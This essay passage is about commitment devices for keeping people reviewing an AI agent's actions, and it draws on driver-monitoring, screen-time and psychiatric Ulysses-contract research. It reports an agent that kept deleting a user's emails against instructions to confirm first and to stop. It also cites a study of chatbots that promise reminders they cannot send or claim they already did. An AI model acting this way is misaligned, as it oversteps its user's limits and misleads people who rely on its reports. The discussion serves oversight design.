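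The questions also have to be about the right things. Nadia could correctly name the customer with the largest refund and still miss that thirty small refunds went to the same address. Planting a known error in the log, as Mitchell and colleagues suggest employers do, would test whether she notices problems. She couldn't plant it herself, because she would know where it was.

Car makers have the same difficulty. Some cars track the driver's eyes or head with a camera, which is harder to fool than a steering sensor. IIHS's *Subaru owners see value in driver attention system* notes that the institute's good rating for these safeguards requires a robust way to detect wandering attention. But Mueller and colleagues point out that no car on the market can detect what a driver is thinking. A driver can look straight ahead without paying attention, much as Nadia can scroll through a log without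 taking it in.

This gate does the most harm when the user has a good reason to skip the test. If Nadia is at the hospital with her son, she can't concentrate on a test, and the agent stays off all weekend. Letting Marcus take the test instead would solve that. She could also allow herself four free skips a year, though someone who tends to put things off may well use them all early in the year.

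How the system responds when Nadia steps in can also affect her willingness to do so. IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* (2024) reports that drivers accustomed to systems that switch off when they steer were less willing to steer or put their hands on the wheel in difficult situations than drivers whose systems let them share the steering. Similarly, if correcting one refund shuts down the shop's agent for the afternoon, Nadia could become less willing to look for mistakes.

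### How strict should the gate be?

Nadia can probably turn off any gate she set up, and she will if it annoys her enough. A strict gate may therefore be less effective than a mild one.

People who try to limit their own phone and internet use often face this problem. *SwitchTube* (Lukoff, Rao and colleagues, 2023) reviews earlier studies in which stricter tools reduced screen time more. But strict blockers frustrate people, who may then abandon them. Users of one tool, HabitLab, tended to start with demanding settings and gradually move to easier ones, while still hoping to return to the demanding ones.

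Lukoff and colleagues tested a much gentler approach with an app for watching YouTube. The Explore version opened on a page of recommended videos. The Focus version opened on a search box and removed autoplay and related videos. The Switch version let people change between the two at any time. Forty-six people who wanted to change how they used YouTube tried each version for a week.

| Average rating out of 7 (median user) | Explore | Focus | Switch |
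|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling in control | 4.1 | 5.0 | 5.4 |
| Satisfaction | 4.2 | 4.8 | 5.3 |
| Fit with personal goals | 4.3 | 4.8 | 5.3 |

Switch scored highest on every measure, but its lead over Focus was statistically significant only for satisfaction. Participants also always used Switch last, so they may have rated it higher because they had got used to the app. Explore was a weak comparison because the researchers had added the word "viral" to every search to make the results more distracting.

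Lukoff and colleagues admit that "adaptable commitment interface", their term for Switch, sounds like a paradox. Someone who can leave without penalty hasn't committed to anything in the narrow sense. They think Switch worked because it kept temptations out of sight at the start. People often searched for a particular video in Focus mode and turned on Explore only after they had found it.

People liked Switch and felt that it suited their goals, but the study didn't test whether they would keep to a limit they had set. They spent longer in Focus than in Explore (a median of 145 minutes a week, against 117), though some said the time was better spent.

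A version for Nadia might open the agent's dashboard to the log every Friday, with everything else one click away. This would work on quiet Fridays, when she only needs the log in front of her, but on ordinary Fridays she would switch to something else.

For those, she could keep the strict gate but make it slow to remove. If it took a week to turn off, turning it off on Friday afternoon wouldn't get her out of that day's review. She would be deciding about next Friday's, which she still thinks is worth doing. She could also still remove the gate if it turned out to be a bad idea.

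Surveys suggest that people may accept strict designs if they understand them. IIHS's *Despite warnings, many people treat partially automated vehicles as self-driving* reports that a slim majority of the owners of Autopilot and Super Cruise, a competing system, who had experienced a lockout found it irritating. But after the researchers explained the purpose of lockouts, most people in the survey agreed that they would feel safer with them. People who accept lockouts in a survey may still find them annoying when driving.

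### Settling the question in advance

Nadia could also reduce what she has to review. If she sets a rule that blocks the agent from refunding more than $500, she doesn't need to search the log for large refunds. The rule is a hard commitment that works whether or not she is paying attention.

The people in Yan's experiment had this opportunity but mostly did not take it. Most of the rules they set required the assistant to ask each time, and 16 of the 35 people chose "ask" for all four kinds of action. Yan calls this a gap between having a preference and committing to it, since "ask" leaves the decision until the request arrives.

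Some people changed their minds when the assistant asked for approval. Before the simulated day began, everyone said what the assistant should do in several example cases. In 56 instances, someone said the assistant should never take an action but set the broader rule to "ask". When the assistant later asked about that action, these people approved it 24 times.

This looks like the reversal that commitment devices are meant to prevent, but present bias may not be the cause. An action can seem, and sometimes be, more reasonable in the middle of a busy day than it did in a list of examples. People also had nothing at stake, because the money and the emails weren't real.

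Users also had good reasons to choose "ask". The 16 "never" rules blocked 31 actions that went beyond the user's instructions, but also 11 that the user's tasks required. A rule against spending money stops the assistant from booking a needed ride to the airport as well as from buying an unwanted lounge pass. Someone who can't predict which requests will come up may reasonably want to see them before deciding.

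That doesn't explain every choice. In the private information category, every action the assistant attempted went beyond its instructions, so choosing "never" would have blocked nothing it was supposed to do. Only 10 of the 35 people chose it, though they couldn't have known beforehand that the assistant would overstep every time.

Narrower rules might make people more willing to commit. Nadia would probably find it easier to ban refunds above $500 than to ban all refunds. Yan suggests that software could notice when someone keeps approving messages to the same person and offer a rule for that recipient alone. It could also show people examples of the requests they would get if they chose "ask".

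Reducing the number of requests alone doesn't seem to be enough. In a third group of 44 people, a language model let eight of the 18 actions through and passed the other ten to the user, including all seven that went too far. These people blocked 53.9% of those seven actions, slightly less than the group that had to decide on every action.

A standing approval instead commits the user to less oversight. When people click "don't ask again", as many Claude Code users do, they give up the chance to refuse similar actions before they happen. This can be sensible for harmless actions, since it saves their attention for risky ones.

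But people often grant a standing approval when they are tired of answering requests, so a decision made impatiently on Friday determines what they will see on Monday. A commitment device instead lets people restrict their later choices while they are thinking clearly.

If Nadia has given the agent a standing approval for refunds, she can read about them in the log only after the money has gone, so her Friday review matters more than it did before. She could limit the damage by having the approval expire each Friday unless she renews it after the review. If she skipped the review, the agent would then need her permission before issuing more refunds.

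### Who makes sure it happens?

Each of these designs depends on something external to Nadia, which must work when she needs it. Ulysses could rely on ropes and a loyal crew, but software is less certain to work, particularly if the AI agent she is supposed to oversee also has to enforce the rule.

Yan mentions a safety researcher who told an agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting emails from her inbox anyway and didn't stop when she told it to. Her instruction was only text for the agent to interpret. If separate software had blocked every deletion until she approved it, how the agent interpreted her instruction wouldn't have mattered.

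Separate software makes mistakes as well. Yan built a program that used a language model to identify which of an agent's tools could, for example, spend money or delete things, and then applied the user's rules to them. In a simulation, a "never" rule failed to stop 14% of the tools it should have blocked and blocked 4% of those it should have let through. Many of the tools were deliberately difficult, so the error rate in ordinary use may be lower. But someone with a "never" rule may stop checking because they think they no longer need to.

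Even a reminder can fail this way. Suppose Nadia asks a chatbot to remind her on Friday to review the log, and it replies that it will. If the chatbot runs only when she writes to it, as many do, she won't get the reminder.

In *Empty Commitments*, Tang, Shen and colleagues (2026) measured how often AI models make promises like this. They gave four small, freely available models 293 requests for a later action, such as sending a reminder or reporting when a job had finished. When the models had no tools for these actions, 37.2% of their replies promised something impossible, and another 8.7% claimed that the model had already done it. A leading model, GPT-6.1 Sol, failed in only 4.4% of its replies, though it also judged all the models' answers, including its own.

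The figure for the small models is probably too high, because the judge sometimes counted a refusal or a question as a promise. Allowing for that, Tang and colleagues estimate a failure rate of at least 31.5%. Requests for reminders did better than most, drawing a promise in 18.4% of replies, compared with 80.2% for requests to remember something for next time.

Giving the small models a scheduling tool helped, but they still failed to schedule 7.6% of the actions they promised and could have scheduled. Telling the models in plain words what they could and couldn't do nearly halved the failures when they had no tools, but made no difference when they had the scheduler. Checking each reply and having the model rewrite the bad ones worked better, though this only removed the promise of a reminder and the user still didn't get one.

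A false promise may leave Nadia worse off than a refusal would. If the chatbot had said it couldn't remind her, she would probably have set an alarm on her phone. In Ericson's model, people who overrate their chance of remembering put tasks off for longer and then forget them. Nadia now thinks she is certain to remember the review, but her real chance is the same as before she asked. She should check that the reminder has appeared in her calendar before she relies on the chatbot.

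## When may a person be held to an earlier decision?

An effective commitment device still binds a person who has changed her mind. Suppose Nadia gives her colleague Marcus the password that restarts the agent and tells him to keep it from her until she has read the log. On Friday she asks him for it without having read the log, and Marcus has to choose which of her two instructions to follow.

Ulysses's crew had the same problem when he ordered them to untie him after telling them not to. In *Ulysses Unbound* (2026), Pelc describes asking students how the crew know which Ulysses to trust. Both orders come from the captain, so rank doesn't settle which one to follow. A crew would normally follow the later order, since a captain who says "north" and then "south" presumably wants to go south. So the crew need a special reason to follow the earlier one.

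Ulysses's crew had a fairly good reason to follow his first order and keep him tied to the mast when he begged for release. He gave that order calmly, knowing what the Sirens would do to him, and he warned the crew that he might beg, so they learned nothing new when he did.

Once he was tied to the mast, Ulysses might have known something that he hadn't known when he gave the order. If he had seen a rock ahead, he would have made much the same signals, and the crew, with wax in their ears, would have added more rope. He also had to endure being tied up, which he didn't when he gave the order. Similarly, Nadia decides on Monday to spend Friday afternoon reading, but she doesn't have to read anything on Monday.

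Economists often assume that a person's earlier view should count over their later one, as Ericson does when measuring welfare. This assumption seems reasonable if the later wish lasts an hour and the person regrets it afterwards. It is much less convincing if the wish lasts for years, because the person may have changed their mind.

### Ulysses contracts in psychiatry

Doctors and courts face this conflict in psychiatry, where a Ulysses contract (also called a self-binding directive) lets people agree, while they are well, to hospital admission and treatment in a future crisis, even if they refuse at the time. *Opportunities and risks of self-binding directives* explains that they can't revoke the contract during such a crisis. These contracts are meant for people with conditions such as bipolar disorder, who may refuse treatment during a manic episode and later wish they had accepted it.

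Futility Closet's *The Ulysses Contract* (2014) retells the case of J.S., a patient who agreed to try an experimental drug and later refused to continue. The research unit's lawyer decided that his earlier consent didn't override the refusal, so the unit withdrew him. Once he was back on his usual medication, he begged for another chance. His plea doesn't prove the lawyer wrong, because J.S. was presumably thinking much as he had when he first agreed, and it isn't surprising that he wanted the same thing again.

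Many people with bipolar disorder like the idea of being bound by their own earlier decisions. Gergel, Das and colleagues (2021), in *Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder*, analysed a survey of 932 people contacted through a British charity. Asked whether a person's advance plan should stand during an episode of illness "even if they no longer agree with it", 77% thought this was a good idea and 10% did not.

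The researchers also analysed written explanations from 565 of them. Of the 463 in favour, 89% said illness distorts their thinking or decisions. One person had already given staff permission to detain them and felt that this "gives back the power to me". Of the 65 opponents, 40% thought their judgement when ill could still be valid. One opponent enjoyed mania and found it productive, but expected psychiatrists to press for treatment anyway.

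About a third of those who gave explanations had experienced detention, so many knew what they would be agreeing to. But only 5.6% of the people on the mailing list completed the survey, and those with strong views may have been more likely to reply. Most respondents were also presumably well when they answered. If so, the survey mainly recorded the opinions of people in the position of Ulysses before he heard the Sirens, and we can't learn from it what they would think while someone was enforcing the contract.

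*Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives* (van Melle, van der Ham and colleagues, 2023) reports interviews with seven patients, 13 professionals and a policy expert who had used these contracts in the Netherlands, where they have legal force. Most of the patients and professionals thought the main benefit was greater autonomy. One participant said that a contract could even make compulsion unnecessary by reminding patients of what they had wanted and persuading them to accept treatment voluntarily.

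There is little evidence on whether making an advance plan binding improves results. *Advance directives in patients with schizophrenia* cites two analyses in which advance plans for psychiatric care reduced involuntary admissions by about a quarter. But those plans were not specifically Ulysses contracts, and many would have let patients change their minds.

### The legal objections

Lawyers and ethicists have worried about these contracts more than the Dutch patients did. Dresser's *Ulysses and the Psychiatrists* (1982) was an early legal analysis of what its subtitle calls the "voluntary commitment contract", with "commitment" here meaning admission to a psychiatric hospital. Van Melle and colleagues cite it among works that criticise such contracts on several grounds:

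- People may be paternalistic towards their own later selves.
- Doctors or relatives may put pressure on them when they write the contract.
- Doctors may enforce it too early.
- It may leave no room for a genuine change of mind.
- The original consent may be out of date by the time anyone relies on it.

*Against Ulysses contracts for patients with borderline personality disorder* points out that doctors would usually enforce these contracts while the patient is probably still legally competent. Competent adults can generally refuse treatment, even unwisely, so a contract enforced then removes this protection just when the patient is trying to use it. This objection is particularly hard to answer because early treatment is one of the main reasons to sign.

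Standing and Lawlor, in *Ulysses Contracts in Psychiatric Care* (2019), reply that competence comes in degrees. A patient who is still legally competent when refusing treatment may be less competent than when they signed the contract. Reduced competence alone can't justify holding someone to an earlier decision, because most people are also less competent when they are tired, and few would want everything they decide in the morning to bind them in the evening. But Standing and Lawlor defend these contracts only for people with severe, recurring illness who have relapsed before and so have already seen what refusing treatment can lead to.

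### How Dutch law decides

The Netherlands is one of the few countries with a law on Ulysses contracts. The first version, *Wet van 20 november 2006 tot wijziging van de Wet bijzondere opnemingen* (2006), appeared in Staatsblad, the official gazette. It allowed a judge to order admission under a contract even if the patient's illness posed no danger.

The present law, which replaced the previous law in 2020, gives the earlier decision less weight. *Autonomy and compulsory care in the Netherlands* (Nauta and Meynen, 2025) explains that before authorising compulsory care, a judge must find that the patient has a mental disorder that creates a risk of harm, and that the care is proportionate and a last resort. Doctors must respect a competent patient's refusal unless the patient's life is in danger or the patient poses a serious risk to others.

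A draft bill would speed up the procedure but keep these conditions. Its explanatory memorandum, internetconsultatie.nl's *Memorie van toelichting*, describes the earlier decision as the starting point when a patient resists and can no longer reasonably weigh their own interests. So, roughly, a Dutch court would tell Ulysses's crew to follow his first order if he was no longer competent and releasing him would be dangerous. Most people in the British survey seemed to assume something similar, since they thought of a contract as applying once illness had impaired their judgement.

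Dutch law answers some of the critics' objections with safeguards. The most basic is a description of the circumstances in which the contract applies. Even a careful description can be hard to use. One patient told van Melle and colleagues that their contract allowed "a bit of excitement", which made it difficult to say when the contract should take effect. Another patient's sister warned staff that the patient was getting ill, but staff had seen the patient the day before and noticed nothing wrong. Within a few weeks it was clear that the sister was right.

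An independent psychiatrist has to check the patient's condition, and a judge decides whether to authorise treatment. This protects patients from a doctor who is too eager to treat them. But a crisis can develop within days, and *Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives* (Scholten and colleagues, 2023), a comparison of three countries, reports that authorisation can take more than four weeks.

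An expiry date limits how long a person can be held to earlier consent. Under the 2006 law, a contract lasted one year unless the patient renewed it, and it could authorise at most six weeks of treatment. The hospital also had to discharge patients as soon as they could reasonably weigh their own interests again. The present law sets no limit on how long a contract stays valid. The memorandum accepts that some contracts will be out of date when doctors need them, but the bill would not require anyone to update them first, because that could delay treatment.

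Finally, people need a way to revise the contract. Dutch patients can change or withdraw theirs at any time while they are competent. Dartmouth Medicine describes Betty, a woman with kidney failure who was getting dialysis under a Ulysses contract even though she insisted that she didn't want it. She was never mentally well long enough to revoke the contract, and it may not have allowed her to anyway. After she developed cancer, an ethics consultation led to hospice care instead of dialysis.

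### Keeping to a plan without a device

People wouldn't need any of these safeguards if they could simply keep to their plans. Some philosophers think a rational person can, a view known as resolute choice. Andreou's *Commitment and Resoluteness in Rational Choice* describes resoluteness as a willingness to stick to a plan even when it conflicts with one's present preferences.

This can seem irrational, because it means doing something one would prefer not to do. One reply is that people should evaluate their way of making decisions, not each act separately. On an ordinary Friday, doing the review feels to Nadia like a loss of 0.4. But each future review is worth 2 (a benefit of 8 for an effort of 6), which feels like 1.4 in advance. If she had to choose between reviewing the log every Friday and never reviewing it, she would choose every Friday, as long as at least one more review remained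 after that day's.

Nadia would most like to skip this week's review and do all the later ones, but she can think the same thing every Friday. Andreou compares this to free riding, as when people want clean air but would rather others took the bus. Nadia never does an ordinary review if she decides each Friday separately, but she does them all without a lock if she adopts the better rule and keeps to it.

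Andreou suggests that paying for a commitment device may then be "needlessly roundabout", and that rational people would need one only to make up for lapses in their resolve. A reminder would be enough for a perfectly resolute person, because they would do the review whenever they thought of it. They could also drop the plan if their child was in hospital, without asking anyone's permission.

But many people can't rely on their resolve. Many of John's savers defaulted even though they had chosen a penalty for defaulting. Resolute choice may be possible for a rational person but still be of little help to someone who has failed at it for years.

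Andreou argues that people who don't look for a commitment device may still be serious about their goal. Suitable devices can be hard to find, and people can put off looking for one just as they put off the original task, even if they care about it a great deal. So if Nadia never asks for a lock, Marcus can't be sure that she doesn't want one, but he can't treat her silence as a request either.

### What a lock costs when circumstances change

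A lock that holds someone to a good plan may also hold them to it after the plan has turned bad. Economists call this the trade-off between commitment and flexibility. Suppose that on some Fridays Nadia has an emergency, which raises the effort of the review from 6 units to 20. The table compares four arrangements as judged in advance, and it leaves out Fridays when she would do the review anyway.

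| Arrangement | Value on an ordinary Friday | Value in an emergency |
|---|---|---|
| No device | 0 | 0 |
| A lock she can't escape | 2 | −12 |
| A penalty of 1 for skipping | 2 | −1 |
| Marcus can excuse her | 2 | 0, if he judges correctly |

The inescapable lock is better than nothing only if emergencies happen on fewer than one Friday in seven. The penalty is worth having unless they happen on more than two Fridays in three. It is large enough to outweigh her temptation of 0.4 on an ordinary Friday, but small enough to pay in an emergency.

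This only works if she chooses the right penalty, which John's clients often seem to have failed to do, and if the temptation is weaker than a real emergency. At the mast, Ulysses would presumably have accepted any penalty to get free, whether he was drawn by the song or had seen a rock. No penalty could have separated the two cases, so he needed someone else to judge between them. The crew would have been better judges if one of them could have heard his reasons without hearing the Sirens.

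### Locks that people request

The psychiatric safeguards also suit a lock that Nadia requests, though a light version is enough. "Friday at four, if I haven't read the log" is a much clearer trigger than the onset of mania. Marcus can decide whether she has a good excuse, as long as he gains nothing either way. A company that charges for each task the agent does would be a worse judge, because it loses money while the agent is locked. The lock could expire after three months unless she renews it, and she could change it sooner with the week's delay suggested above.

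A psychiatric patient who refuses treatment may go without it until the court decides, whereas Nadia's lock stays on until Marcus removes it. Delay therefore favours the patient's later decision but Nadia's earlier one. If her son is in hospital and Marcus doesn't answer his phone, she needs another way to remove the lock. It could open after an hour and notify Marcus. She might occasionally take advantage of this, but a missed review is less harmful than keeping the lock on during a serious emergency.

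A plain reminder hardly needs these safeguards, because the recipient can ignore it. An expiry date would still be useful, because someone who gave up running two years ago doesn't need a daily reminder to run and may start ignoring other messages too.

### Prompts and locks that others impose

If Nadia's employer installs the lock without asking her, the employer needs a different justification. When she objects on Friday, she isn't going back on her own decision, so her employer can't claim to be defending that decision. She did accept the job, but accepting a job isn't the same as foreseeing a particular weakness and asking for help with it.

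Protecting other people is often a good reason to hold someone to an earlier decision. If Nadia misses a mistake, customers may lose money. A driver who ignores the road may kill someone who never agreed to take that risk. Similarly, under Dutch psychiatric law, a serious risk to others can justify treating even a competent patient who refuses and has never signed a contract. *Differential treatment of individuals with mental health conditions in high-consequence decision-making* adds that doctors can also override an advance refusal if the patient meets the legal criteria for compulsory care. In these cases, the danger justifies treatment, whatever the patient decided earlier.

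The Dutch criteria suggest asking whether an imposed prompt is necessary, whether it is likely to work, and whether the harm is serious enough to justify the interruption. A prompt is a trivial burden compared with detention, so it needs far less justification, but it should still do some good. Most of Anthropic's testers approved a clearly dangerous command. If a software maker requires approval for every command in order to protect other people, a result like that is a reason to look for something better, such as blocking the most dangerous commands outright.

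An employer might also argue that a prompt is for the user's own good, since naive people won't ask for a commitment device themselves. This could justify a mild prompt, but only with evidence that it leaves people better off. Carrera and colleagues estimated that gym contracts left even the people who chose them worse off on average, so it isn't safe to assume that people benefit from contracts they didn't choose.

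Employers and software makers also have their own interests. An approval request records that the user said yes, which may help a company blame the user after an accident, whether or not the request made an accident less likely. A regulator has less reason to shift blame, but it can keep a useless rule for years if nobody has to check whether it works.

The people who get these prompts usually can't cancel them, so whoever imposes them should set an expiry date and provide a way to revise them. A regulator could let a rule lapse after two years unless there was evidence that it prevented harm. An employer could let staff challenge a lock and have someone other than its designer decide.

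Sometimes a lock has both kinds of justification. Suppose Nadia requested hers and then, on a calm Monday, decides she no longer wants it. If the review mattered only to her, Marcus should give her the password. But customers still need someone to check their refunds, so her employer may insist on keeping the lock. The employer would then be holding her to a duty to the customers, and her earlier decision would no longer matter.
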